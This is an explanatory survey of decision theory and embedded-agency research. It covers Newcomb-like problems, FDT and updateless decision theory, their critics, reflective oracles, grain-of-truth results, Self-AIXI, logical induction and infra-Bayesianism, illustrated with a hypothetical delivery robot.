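In the philosopher Derek Parfit's example, a driver finds a hitchhiker dying in the desert. She will take him to the city only if she expects him to pay her $1,000 once they arrive, and she can't force him to. Suppose she predicts correctly 99% of the time whether a hitchhiker will pay, and he values his own death at −$1,000,000. Hitchhikers who would pay lose 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 on average. Those who wouldn't lose 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. But once a hitchhiker is in the city, CDT and EDT both recommend keeping the money, because paying no longer gets him anything and isn't evidence of anything he wants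 to be true. A hitchhiker who follows either theory and foresees this can't honestly promise to pay.

Counterfactual mugging removes even the benefit of having been rescued. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid on tails. According to *Timeline of decision theory*, Vladimir Nesov introduced the problem in March 2009. Before the toss, being willing to pay is worth

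$$\tfrac12\times10{,}000-\tfrac12\times100=4{,}950$$

dollars. After the coin lands tails, paying simply loses $100. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an encyclopedia entry, notes that agents following CDT or EDT would agree to pay if someone asked them beforehand, and refuse when the time came. An updateless agent pays because it still counts the heads branch at its original probability. The predictor doesn't need to be especially good. If he is right with probability *q* about both payers and refusers, being willing to pay is better in advance whenever *q* is above 0.505.

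A card game from Demski and Garrabrant has the same structure with a less exotic predictor. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that it is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. Bob's payoff gives him a reason to state his true belief, and he understands how Alice thinks. If her card is low, showing it makes *p* 0, so she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws a high card.

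| Alice's policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show low cards | $0 | $1 | 50 cents |
| Never show | 25 cents | 25 cents | 25 cents |

Never showing her card is the better policy, although it costs her 25 cents when the card is low. Poker players face similar choices whenever they avoid revealing a pattern to an opponent.

Updateless agents still use their observations, since a policy can specify a different act for each one. Dai gives the example of an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states the probability of red, and it wants the best average score under a standard rule for rewarding accurate predictions. The best policy is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is also the probability Bayes' rule gives.

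### Six theories in one scheme

A theory can therefore change what the agent varies without changing when it assesses the choice, or the other way round. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) separates the two changes by giving each ordinary variable in a causal graph a second variable, its "mechanism", which determines how the ordinary variable responds to its causes. The mechanism for an act *D* is the agent's decision rule, written *D̃*. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow from the decision rule to the prediction's mechanism represents the predictor's study of the agent.

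The three main theories then use different formulas for expected utility:

$$\text{EDT: }\mathbb{E}[U\mid D,\text{Obs}]\qquad \text{CDT: }\mathbb{E}[U\mid do(D),\text{Obs}]\qquad \text{FDT: }\mathbb{E}[U\mid do(\tilde D)]$$

"Obs" stands for what the agent has observed, and it is missing from the formula for FDT. An updateless theory varies the decision rule and leaves out the observations. FDT also uses a different graph from CDT, in which changing the agent's decision rule changes every rule that comes from the same source code. MacDermott and colleagues call this logical causation. Combining the two choices gives six theories, which they compare on Newcomb's problem, a version with two transparent boxes, and the twin prisoner's dilemma:

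| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| FDT with updating | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT takes one box because the predictor has examined the agent's decision rule, so changing the rule changes the prediction. But it defects against a twin, because the agent's rule doesn't affect the twin's, which is a separate physical object. FDT with updating, which is close to timeless decision theory, cooperates with the twin but takes both boxes when it can see the million. Full FDT needs both changes to give its answers in all three problems.

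In the version with transparent boxes, a 99% accurate predictor puts in the million if she predicts that the agent would take one box on seeing it. Agents who would take both boxes either way get $11,000 on average, while those who would take one box if they see the million and both if they don't get $990,010. If she predicted what the agent would do without specifying what it sees, an agent could prove her wrong every time by taking one box only when the million was missing. Predicting its response to a full box avoids this problem, because that response is part of the agent's decision rule and doesn't depend on what she puts in the box.

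MacDermott and colleagues suspect that updateless EDT is good enough for most purposes. It disagrees with FDT mainly in problems such as the smoking lesion, whose definition philosophers question, and it needs only statistical information about how decision rules correlate with outcomes. FDT requires knowledge of logical causation, and nobody can yet say how an agent could learn that from observation.

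### Evidence from choices not yet made

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes two ways to extend EDT to an agent that acts more than once. Under sequential action-evidential decision theory, the agent conditions on its past and on the act it is considering now. Under sequential policy-evidential decision theory, it also conditions on what it will do later.

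In one example, a parasite makes people want to pet kittens. The agent can pay a doctor to find and remove the parasite, and may meet a kitten afterwards. Suppose the parasite does 100 units of harm, the doctor costs 10, and the agent thinks it has the parasite with probability 0.2. Suppose also that only 5% of agents whose policy is to leave kittens alone have the parasite. An action-evidential agent expects to lose 20 without treatment, so it goes to the doctor. A policy-evidential agent treats its policy of leaving kittens alone as evidence that it doesn't have the parasite, and lowers the probability to 0.05. It expects to lose only 5 without treatment, so it doesn't go.

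CDT has only one natural extension, because intervening on a later choice doesn't change what the agent should believe about whether it already has a parasite. Both evidential versions condition on everything the agent has seen so far, so neither is updateless, even though one has "policy" in its name. After the coin lands tails in counterfactual mugging, both would refuse to pay.

### What a CDT agent would turn itself into

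Before the coin toss or the trip through the desert, an agent following CDT would bind itself to pay if it could. Software may be able to do this by rewriting itself. Suppose the delivery robot follows CDT and can replace its program at seven in the morning. One predictor will copy the program at eight and use the copy to decide what to put in the boxes in a Newcomb problem. The new program affects that prediction, so under CDT the robot should choose a program that takes only one of this predictor's boxes. Another predictor made her copy at six. Nothing the robot does at seven can affect her prediction, so under CDT the new program should take both of her boxes, even if she is as accurate as the first predictor.

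The successor would therefore act like an updateless agent when the rewrite can affect a prediction, and like a CDT agent when it can't. It would cooperate with copies of itself made after seven and defect against a twin made at six. The time of the rewrite would affect its choices for as long as it ran.

Yudkowsky and Soares think a theory can't be the right account of rational choice if it advises agents to stop using it. According to them, the causal theorists Simon Burgess and James Joyce accept that a rational agent may be inconsistent over time in this way. Yudkowsky also distinguishes Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion by asking whether a CDT agent would bind itself in advance. Before the prediction, the agent would bind itself to take one box, but it would not bind itself to avoid smoking, because that wouldn't prevent the cancer.

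FDT makes such commitments unnecessary. Suppose a blackmailer has information whose release would cost the agent $1,000,000. He threatens her only if he predicts that she will pay him $1,000, and he releases the information if she then refuses. CDT and EDT both recommend paying once the threat arrives, so agents known to follow them are good targets. Under FDT, paying costs $1,000, because an agent who would pay always receives the threat. If the blackmailer wrongly threatens a refuser with probability ε, refusing costs $1,000,000ε on average, so she should refuse whenever ε is below 0.1%. This applies even when she has already received the threat and knows that he made a mistake.

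### Blackmail that has already arrived

Schwarz finds FDT's advice on blackmail insane. Suppose someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and is sure that nothing like this will happen again. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse rarely receive threats. But this person has already received one, and refusing can't prevent it now. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

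In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill gives a more extreme case. A player must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the player and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation chose the right box. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion predictions, and left a note saying that the player would take the right box. FDT recommends taking the left box.

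If only the average payoff calculated before the prediction matters, this advice is correct unless the player would pay more than $10²⁶ to avoid burning to death. A player who always takes the right box loses $100 almost every time, while one who always takes the left box almost never meets a bomb. MacAskill objects that the player in this case has already met one. He thinks any acceptable theory must satisfy his principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that an agent who knows exactly what each option will lead to should take the best one.

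In a reply to MacAskill, Demski argues that a decision problem should include a description of how agents get into it. In the bomb case, an agent who takes the left box will almost never see a bomb there, so Demski evaluates the choice over all the ways the story could have gone. On this view, the player with the bomb is like a gambler who made an excellent bet and lost. But unlike the gambler, who can't withdraw the bet after seeing the result, MacAskill's player can still take the other box.

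The case also depends on whether the simulated player saw a bomb. One commenter on MacAskill's critique points out that if it didn't, a real player who does see one can take the right box without affecting the prediction. The best policy is then to take the left box when it is empty and the right box when the left one holds a bomb, so UDT recommends the same choice as MacAskill. If the simulated player also saw a bomb, the disagreement remains. Even then, the simulated player has a reason to take the left box only if it cares what happens to the real player.

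### Which agents do better?

Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for FDT is that agents who follow it end up with more utility. Schwarz replies that this depends on which agents are compared. People who pay do better among those who have already received a threat, but people known to refuse do better among everyone who might receive one. He accepts that selfish FDT agents often get more utility on average across the whole population, but he prefers to test a theory on a wide range of problems without asking how agents came to face them, and selfish CDT agents usually do better on that test.

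No theory can win in every environment, since someone could always punish the agents who follow it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore claim only that FDT does best in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the problem at hand. They admit they have no formal definition of fairness. In a game that punishes anyone who acts like an FDT agent, the outcome depends only on behaviour, but an FDT agent always loses. MacAskill and Schwarz object that the claim means little without a neutral definition. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026) replies that people who reject the idea of fair problems wouldn't hold any other way of making decisions to the same standard.

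One of Schwarz's examples shows how hard it is to compare the theories fairly. A man is deciding whether to have a child, which would make him miserable. He believes that his father followed FDT and faced the same choice. If FDT recommended not having children, he probably wouldn't exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none. FDT therefore recommends having the child, and Schwarz concludes that CDT agents have better lives here. But a CDT agent has the better life only if his father decided differently from him. If sons always follow the same theory as their fathers, most CDT agents are never born. Whether that counts against CDT depends again on whether the comparison includes how agents come to face the choice.

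UDT has a clearer standard for the best policy, which Demski defines as the one with the highest expected utility according to the agent's own prior. He says this definition works for single-player games but doesn't yet cover games with several players or uncertainty about mathematics. A causal theorist can accept the calculation and still deny that it determines what an agent should do after an observation.

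MacAskill would keep the two questions apart by using CDT to evaluate acts, characters and rules separately. Paying the blackmailer can then be the right act even though the right character to have is one that refuses. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) suggests treating the theory's recommendations as cooperation with one's past self, which need not be part of decision theory.

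As with one-boxing, a developer who follows CDT can write a program that refuses blackmail and pays the driver, if the predictions are made after the program is written. Schwarz would get some of the same behaviour by changing the utility function. An agent with enough pride would rather suffer exposure than pay, and one that cares about its twin would cooperate. Such agents would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations almost never arise. That is more plausible for people than for programs, because others can copy a program and run it to predict its choice.

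### Which function is the agent computing?

The other objections apply even to someone who likes FDT's answers. To use the theory, an agent has to know which systems compute its decision function. MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about this. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one would not. It computes the negative of each answer if the sign has its usual meaning, but the same function as the ordinary calculator if the sign means "positive" in that country. The physical process is the same either way, so which function it computes depends on how people read the display.

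Looser standards for what counts as the same function include too many systems. If some process in the American economy happened to match the agent's decision function step by step, the agent would have to suppose that its choice changed the economy too. Demski replies that other theories also have trouble with agents that are physical programs and can prove things about themselves, but this doesn't solve the problem. The problem is least serious for exact copies of a program with the same inputs and outputs, and much harder for a predictor who reaches the same answers by another method.

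A predictor may not compute anything like the agent's function. MacAskill suggests that Scots might tend to take one box and the English two, so a predictor could do better than chance by asking where people come from. FDT then seems to recommend taking both boxes, although the usual argument for one-boxing doesn't depend on how the predictor works. Demski suggests that FDT's defenders could accept this result.

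*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, sharpens the difficulty with two predictors that always make the same predictions, including the same mistakes. One checks for a gene and the other runs a simulation. FDT recommends taking two boxes with the first predictor and one box with the second, even if the only difference is which of two identical signals reaches the boxes first. A defender can reply that what matters is what would happen if the agent's function returned something else, and that only the simulation would then change. But this reply requires a theory of logical counterfactuals.

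Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of such a theory the main drawback of FDT. They reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, and that an agent only needs to reason about how predictions of its own choice would change. But mathematicians usually do this without knowing whether the conjecture is true, while an agent may be able to prove what its function returns.

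Schwarz adds that supposing a different output makes an agent's probabilities incoherent, because the agent supposes a false mathematical statement while remaining certain of the axioms that refute it. He therefore doubts Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that Joyce's representation theorem for CDT also covers FDT. The theorem assumes that the agent's probabilities are coherent and that, when the agent supposes an act, it performs that act in the supposed situation. The blackmail case conflicts with the second assumption, because supposing that the function returns "refuse" makes it likely that no letter arrives and the agent therefore has nothing to refuse.

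*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) accepts that FDT's definitions have problems, but argues that well-defined variants can be built that achieve what FDT attempted.

### A prior for every situation

UDT can avoid some of these puzzles when the problem comes with a complete list of possible situations and their probabilities, as counterfactual mugging and the card game do. A real agent has to supply the list itself, and the number of possible policies grows quickly. With one frost light and two routes, the delivery robot has four policies. With five lights, there are 32 possible readings and 2³² policies, or about 4.3 billion. With ten lights, there are about 10³⁰⁸ policies. An agent could wait until an observation occurs before working out its response, but it would still have to consider every situation that its response might affect.

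The prior also affects an updateless agent's decisions for longer than it affects those of an agent that updates. After seeing the coin land tails, an updating agent no longer needs to know how likely heads was, but an updateless agent still uses that probability to decide whether to pay. With these stakes and a perfect predictor, it should pay if the prior probability of heads was above about 1%, and refuse if it was lower. If its designers gave it a bad prior, seeing tails doesn't correct the error. And if the prior contains no world in which a predictor rewards people for paying, the agent has no reason to pay such a predictor when it meets one.

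In Dai's design, the programmer must write down every program that might be the world and how much the agent cares about each. At least some of those programs must contain the agent's own code. The design also depends on a module for mathematical intuition, which has to assign probabilities to results that the agent hasn't yet calculated. Dai said that how to handle this uncertainty was an open problem.

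## How can an agent hold beliefs about a world that contains it?

An updateless agent needs a prior that covers every situation its policy might affect, including worlds that run its own code. An agent that updates needs a broad prior too, because Bayes' rule can't raise the probability of a hypothesis that started at zero. If the agent is part of its world, its prior may leave out the true hypothesis for two reasons. The agent is smaller than the world, so it can't store a complete description of the world. Its beliefs are also part of the world, so they can change the facts they are about.

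Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the second problem with a road under construction. Someone has to map the road's final route, but the builders will see the map and build the road somewhere else. No map will be accurate, however much the mapmaker knows. The delivery robot would have the same problem if it published a forecast of which route will be crowded and students used the forecast to pick the other one.

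A prior has a "grain of truth" if it gives the true world some positive probability. Machine learning researchers usually assume this for convenience. The assumption may be unrealistic but is seldom self-contradictory, though it can be when the world reacts to the agent's beliefs.

### Bayesian learning without a grain of truth

One guarantee survives when the truth is missing. Think of each hypothesis *h* as an expert who states a probability for every observation. An expert who gave probability *q* to what actually happened loses log₂(1/*q*) bits, so confident mistakes cost the most. If the agent's prior gives *h* the weight π(*h*), then over any number of observations

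$$\text{loss of agent}\;\le\;\text{loss of }h+\log_2\frac{1}{\pi(h)}$$

This holds because the agent's probability for the whole sequence is a weighted sum that includes π(*h*) times the probability *h* gave that sequence. An agent that starts with a weight of 1/8 on some expert will therefore never fall more than 3 bits behind it. AIXI's prior includes every computable predictor, so AIXI predicts nearly as well as any of them, even if no program could compute the world.

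Predictions that are good relative to the experts may still be bad. Suppose the robot considers only two hypotheses, that the courtyard is icy on 20% of mornings or on 80%, and starts out undecided. In fact, half of all mornings are icy, at random. Each icy morning multiplies the odds in favour of 80% by 4, and each dry one divides them by 4. Once there have been five more icy mornings than dry ones, the odds are 1,024 to 1. Later there will have been five more dry mornings than icy ones, and the robot will be just as sure of 20%. It will swing between the two for ever, without falling more than 1 bit behind either hypothesis. Whenever it is sure of 20%, it takes the courtyard, which is really worth 0, even though the road is worth 5.

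Demski and Garrabrant also note that without a grain of truth, the agent's estimates of averages and hidden quantities may be far off, and it may identify the wrong causes. They add that all the known results about how well AIXI acts, as opposed to how well it predicts, assume that the truth is in the prior.

### Players who have to predict one another

In a game, an agent's world includes the other players' strategies, which depend on what those players believe about the agent. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. If either player could predict the other's choice with certainty, the other would have a reason to change it.

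Game theorists usually solve this with a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each is a best reply to the rest. In matching pennies, both players show heads half the time, and neither can do better by switching, even if they know the other's strategy. But this assumes the players already have correct beliefs about each other, and doesn't explain how they could learn them.

In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that in an infinitely repeated game, Bayesian players whose priors contain a grain of truth about one another eventually play approximately a Nash equilibrium. The grain of truth problem is to find such priors. This requires a large set of strategies that also contains the best strategies for players who are unsure which strategy in the set they face.

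Most sets of strategies don't always contain the best reply for a Bayesian player who expects an opponent from the same set, as Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) show in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*. They consider strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. A Bayesian player who expects an opponent of this kind does best with a strategy of the same kind, so the set contains the best reply. If we add tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best reply may no longer be in the set. A Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than whatever it is reasoning about, which is impossible for both players when they are reasoning about each other.

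### How a reflective oracle answers questions about itself

A program can predict another program by running it, but if two programs do this to each other, neither finishes. Ordinary oracles, such as the halting oracle, don't solve the problem, because they can answer questions about all ordinary programs but not about programs that consult the oracle itself. In 2015 Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described a reflective oracle, which can answer questions about programs that consult it.

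A query to a reflective oracle has three parts: a program *T* that can toss coins and consult the oracle, an input *x*, and a threshold *p*. It asks whether *T* outputs 1 on input *x* with a probability greater than *p*. For programs that always output 0 or 1, the rules are:

- If the probability is greater than *p*, the oracle answers yes.
- If the probability is less than *p*, the oracle answers no.
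- If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

The third rule prevents the liar paradox. A program could query the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with a probability greater than 1/2, and then do the opposite of what the answer suggests. An oracle that always gave the same answer would be wrong, because the program outputs 0 after a yes and 1 after a no.

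Suppose the oracle answers yes with probability *q*, so the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − *q*. If *q* is below 1/2, the program outputs 1 more than half the time, and the first rule requires *q* to be 1. If *q* is above 1/2, the second rule requires *q* to be 0. Only *q* = 1/2 is consistent, because the program then outputs 1 exactly half the time and the third rule allows the random answer. If the threshold were 0.7 instead, the oracle would have to answer yes 30% of the time.

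An agent can find any such program's probability as precisely as it likes by asking about one threshold after another and halving the range each time, so little information is lost at the threshold. Some programs may run forever without an output, and the oracle divides the probability of that happening between the outputs 0 and 1.

An agent can use the same device to choose. Suppose its values for two routes lie between 0 and 1. It writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

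$$\frac{V(\text{courtyard})-V(\text{road})+1}{2}$$

and asks whether this is greater than 1/2. If the courtyard is worth 0.6 and the road 0.5, the probability is 0.55, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes the courtyard. If the routes are equally good, the answer may be random, but then either route will do. This explains how agents that only maximise expected utility can end up randomising in matching pennies. They are indifferent between heads and tails, and the oracle breaks the tie in proportions that keep everyone's predictions true.

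No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike and colleagues prove that at least one is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settle on the oracle's answers.

### Agents that learn about one another

Leike and colleagues use a reflective oracle to build a set of environments that includes every computable one. The set also includes environments where other agents choose optimally while uncertain about which environment in the set they are in. Each agent's prior can therefore include worlds with other agents as powerful as itself, which solves the grain of truth problem.

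Agents whose beliefs contain a grain of truth may still fail to learn to play well if they don't know what game they are in. Leike and colleagues give an example with matching pennies. The first player repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always shows heads, so the first wins two-thirds of the rounds. Each could win every round by adapting to the other. But each has a prior that assigns high probability to never getting a reward again if it departs from its routine. Both therefore consider it too risky to experiment, and they never learn that this belief is false.

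Leike and colleagues' remedy is Thompson sampling. The agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then draws again. This makes it try things that a cautious Bayesian agent would avoid. Leike and colleagues prove that if all the agents do this, the probability that each agent's policy is within ε of its best reply approaches 1 over time, for any margin ε. The agents reach an approximate Nash equilibrium in any computable environment, without being told the rules or even that other agents exist. They may still have false beliefs about situations that never come up.

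In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), including Leike and Taylor, prove the case Kalai and Lehrer asked about, in which the players know the game and don't experiment. They found that the 2016 paper hadn't fully proved it. In matching pennies, two Bayesian players who care mostly about the current round eventually show each side about half the time.

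Earlier theorems seemed to rule this out. John Nachbar had shown that no set of strategies can meet a list of reasonable-looking conditions. One condition is, roughly, that for every random strategy in the set, there is also a deterministic one whose next move the random strategy always gives at least some minimum probability. Wyeth and colleagues show that their set breaks this condition because it contains a random strategy that every deterministic strategy in the set eventually contradicts.

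The solution assumes that all the players consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for separate agents in the real world, but more reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

### Self-AIXI and predicting one's own actions

AIXI plans by working out its best action at every future step. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, predicts its future actions instead. It has beliefs ξ about its environment and separate beliefs ζ about its own policy. After a history *h*, it chooses

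$$a\in\arg\max_{a}\,Q_{\xi}^{\zeta}(h,a)$$

where *Q* is the reward it expects if it takes action *a* now and then behaves as ζ predicts. When a robot of this kind picks a route, it forecasts tomorrow's choice from its own record, much as it would forecast the weather. Wyeth and colleagues suggest that people do something similar, since we make plans without knowing which strategy we will end up following.

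Self-AIXI needs a grain of truth about itself, meaning that ζ must give some weight to the policy the agent actually follows. Otherwise, its self-predictions may never become accurate. Catt and colleagues assumed that ζ included this policy but didn't construct a set of policies for which that was true. Wyeth and colleagues constructed one using a reflective oracle.

As Kim and Lee (2026) explain in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, the original proof that Self-AIXI learns to act optimally also relied on unjustified assumptions, including one about how the agent would behave after histories it doesn't normally produce. They fix this by adding random exploration, so the agent keeps seeing where its other actions lead. They prove that, given a grain of truth, the agent eventually comes within ε of the best achievable value, where ε depends on how often it explores.

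Kim and Lee also propose an agent called AIQI, which has no model of the environment. It predicts how much reward will follow each action and takes the action with the highest prediction, except when it occasionally explores. Because that reward depends on what the agent does later, every prediction is partly about itself, so AIQI also needs a grain of truth about its own behaviour. If it has one, it too comes within ε of optimal. This is evidence against the idea that a highly capable agent must have a separate world model.

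This is a disadvantage for AIQI when it learns from another agent's experience. If its record comes from a robot that always fell at the second corner of the courtyard, AIQI may learn that the courtyard is bad, even though it would turn the corner safely itself. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can fail in cases of this kind where AIXI would learn to act optimally.

Self-AIXI predicts itself, but it still isn't part of its own world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that Self-AIXI's beliefs about its policy are separate from its beliefs about the environment. Self-AIXI therefore has no hypothesis in which one piece of code produces both the robot's choice and the campus scheduler's forecast of that choice.

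### Why joint AIXI can miss a simple pattern

Joint AIXI does have such hypotheses, because it uses one distribution for both actions and percepts. But Wyeth and Hutter showed that it can fail to learn an environment that repeats each action back as a percept. The alternating actions and percepts might be 0 0 1 1 1 1 0 0, and a person who sees this sequence soon notices that every second symbol copies the one before.

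The difficulty arises because joint AIXI's actions are harder to compute than anything in its hypotheses, so it has no grain of truth about its own behaviour. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

Their positive result is that joint AIXI learns every deterministic environment, whatever actions the adversary picks, if its probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, so that 0.6 and 0.3 become 2/3 and 1/3. The lost probability must therefore have gone to the possibility that the sequence ends, rather than to the wrong percept. Martin, Everitt and Hutter interpret the sequence ending as the agent's death.

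Wyeth and Hutter mention another possible repair, which keeps the hypotheses that jointly describe actions and percepts but changes their weights only according to how well they predict percepts. The resulting beliefs always give a sequence of percepts at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the original AIXI would give it, so an agent with these beliefs can learn the copying environment. They think this mixture may combine elements of causal and evidential decision theory, but they don't develop it. They consider the version of AIXI that uses a reflective oracle an excellent approach, mainly because a limit-computable reflective oracle exists, so a program can approximate this agent better the longer it runs.

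### Logical induction

An agent with a reflective oracle has unlimited computing power and knows every consequence of its beliefs. A real robot might know every line of the scheduler's program and still not know what the program will output, because running it takes an hour. This is called logical uncertainty. The answer follows from what the robot already knows, but the robot hasn't worked it out.

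Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for uncertainty about logical truths, since it gives each of them a probability of 1. Demski and Garrabrant explain why an agent can't solve this by starting with a rough prior over mathematical statements and updating it on each new theorem. By a theorem of Gödel's, no program can assign probabilities that agree with all the consequences of a rich enough theory, such as arithmetic. A computable prior therefore contains no correct hypothesis, and its probabilities can swing back and forth as the agent sees more proofs.

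In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays £1 if the statement turns out to be true and nothing if false, so a price of 30p represents a probability of 0.3. The traders are programs that have to decide quickly. The prices count as good if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

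Suppose the market prices statements about the digits of a number long before anyone has calculated them. It always charges 5p for "this digit is a 7", but one digit in ten turns out to be a 7. A trader that buys one share each time will gain 5p per digit on average, and its profits will grow without limit. The market can prevent this only by moving its prices towards 10p. Its prices then match the probability a sensible mathematician would give, even though each digit was already determined.

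The traditional standard for rational beliefs requires that nobody can offer the agent a set of bets on which it is certain to lose. But an agent that doesn't know all the consequences of its beliefs can always lose to someone who has worked out more of them. Logical induction relaxes the standard, requiring protection only against bets that a limited program can find.

A logical inductor can give an agent reasonable probabilities for what its own code, or a predictor's, will output before anyone has run it. A standard Bayesian agent lacks these probabilities, which led to the division by zero. A logical inductor might also serve as part of the mathematical intuition module in Dai's updateless design.

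Logical induction doesn't tell the agent what would happen if its code returned something else. In the five-and-ten problem, a rich trader in the inductor's market can still keep the agent taking the $5. Logical induction also doesn't provide the fixed point of view that updateless decision theory requires. A logical inductor's early prices are poor, so an agent that used them to choose its policy would be relying on bad mathematics. Its later prices incorporate results that the agent might do better to ignore, as it ignores the result of the coin toss in counterfactual mugging. Demski and Garrabrant list combining logical induction with updateless decision theory as an open problem.

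A commenter on the forum post *Embedded World-Models* objected more generally that such ideals describe only the benefits of computation that a real agent can't carry out. Logical induction may use more computing time than any of the traders it has to match, just as AIXI's predictions are uncomputable although its hypotheses are computable. A real agent is always in the position of a trader. Another commenter replied that exact search is an infeasible ideal in chess too, yet searching a few moves ahead and then guessing works well. The first commenter answered that many different methods approximate the same ideal, so the ideal can't explain why one works better than another. That seems right about logical induction, which shows that good beliefs about unfinished calculations are possible but not how a robot with one second to spare should form them.

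### The Löbian limit on self-trust

An agent that learns has to rely on conclusions it hasn't reached yet. A driver going to a new city plans her route but not every turn of the wheel, because she trusts herself to handle the details later. Demski and Garrabrant call this kind of trust Vingean reflection. The agent expects its future self to pursue its goals well, but it can't predict exactly what that self will do.

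Löb's theorem makes it hard to justify such trust by proof. Suppose the delivery robot will install an update only if it can prove that the new version is safe. The new version uses the same formal system and enters the courtyard only after proving that entering is safe. To approve the update on general grounds, the robot needs to reason that the new version acts only on what it proves, and that whatever it proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, the system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove. The robot would therefore have to prove every future crossing safe itself before approving the update, which would leave little use for a more capable successor. If the robot instead assumed that everything its own system proves is true, the system would become inconsistent.

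The robot could instead approve a version that uses a weaker formal system, since a strong system can sometimes prove that a weaker one is reliable. But that version could approve only a version with an even weaker system, so every update would reduce what the robot could prove.

Trust without any justification has its own problem, which Demski and Garrabrant call the procrastination paradox. Suppose the robot has to post a letter, but it doesn't matter on which day. Each morning it is confident that tomorrow's robot will get the letter posted, so it waits. It reasons the same way every morning, so the letter is never posted. The known ways of avoiding both problems work only for limited kinds of agent, such as ones that look for an option that is good enough rather than the best.

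### Infra-Bayesianism

The approaches so far mostly try to give the agent beliefs that include the truth, or something close to it. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, tries to do without this. A hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent doesn't assign probabilities to the members of the set. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. The agent values each policy at the lowest expected utility that any member gives it, and chooses the policy with the highest value.

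A small agent can use such a hypothesis to state the few things it knows and leave the rest open. Suppose the robot knows only that the chance of ice is between 0.1 and 0.3. At worst, the courtyard is worth 10 − 20 × 0.3 = 4, so the robot takes the road, which is worth 5. If it had assumed a probability of 0.2, it would have taken the courtyard.

Worst-case reasoning can make an agent abandon its own plans when it learns something. Suppose there are two possible worlds, A and B, and the frost light is on half the time in both. The robot has a choice to make only when it is on:

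| | Light on, courtyard | Light on, road | Light off |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| World B | 0 | 4 | 10 |

Before the robot sees the light, the policy of taking the courtyard averages 5 in both worlds, so its worst case is 5. The policy of taking the road averages 2 in world A and 7 in world B, so its worst case is 2, and the robot prefers the courtyard. But if the light comes on and the robot ignores the mornings when the light would have been off, the courtyard's worst case is 0 and the road's is 4, so the robot switches to the road.

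Infra-Bayesian updating prevents this by keeping the value of what didn't happen. Each member of the set becomes a pair, which values a return *f* at

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]+b$$

where μ is a probability distribution, λ is the weight of what the agent has observed, and *b* is the value from the possibilities it has ruled out. When the light comes on, λ is 1/2 in both worlds, while *b* is 0 in world A and 5 in world B. The courtyard is then worth 5 + 0 in world A and 0 + 5 in world B, so its worst case is still 5. The road's is still 2, and the robot keeps to its plan. Like an updateless agent, it continues to take account of events that it knows didn't happen. If the set has only one member, the method reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

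In May 2026, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues reported the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agents in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. The agents handle only simple repeated choices, with no states to move between. In one experiment, agents chose between two slot machines. The first paid 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and the probabilities could change at every step, possibly chosen by an adversary. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second machine, which guaranteed it an average payoff of at least 0.4. The Bayesian agents it beat were each certain of one extreme pair of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second machine.

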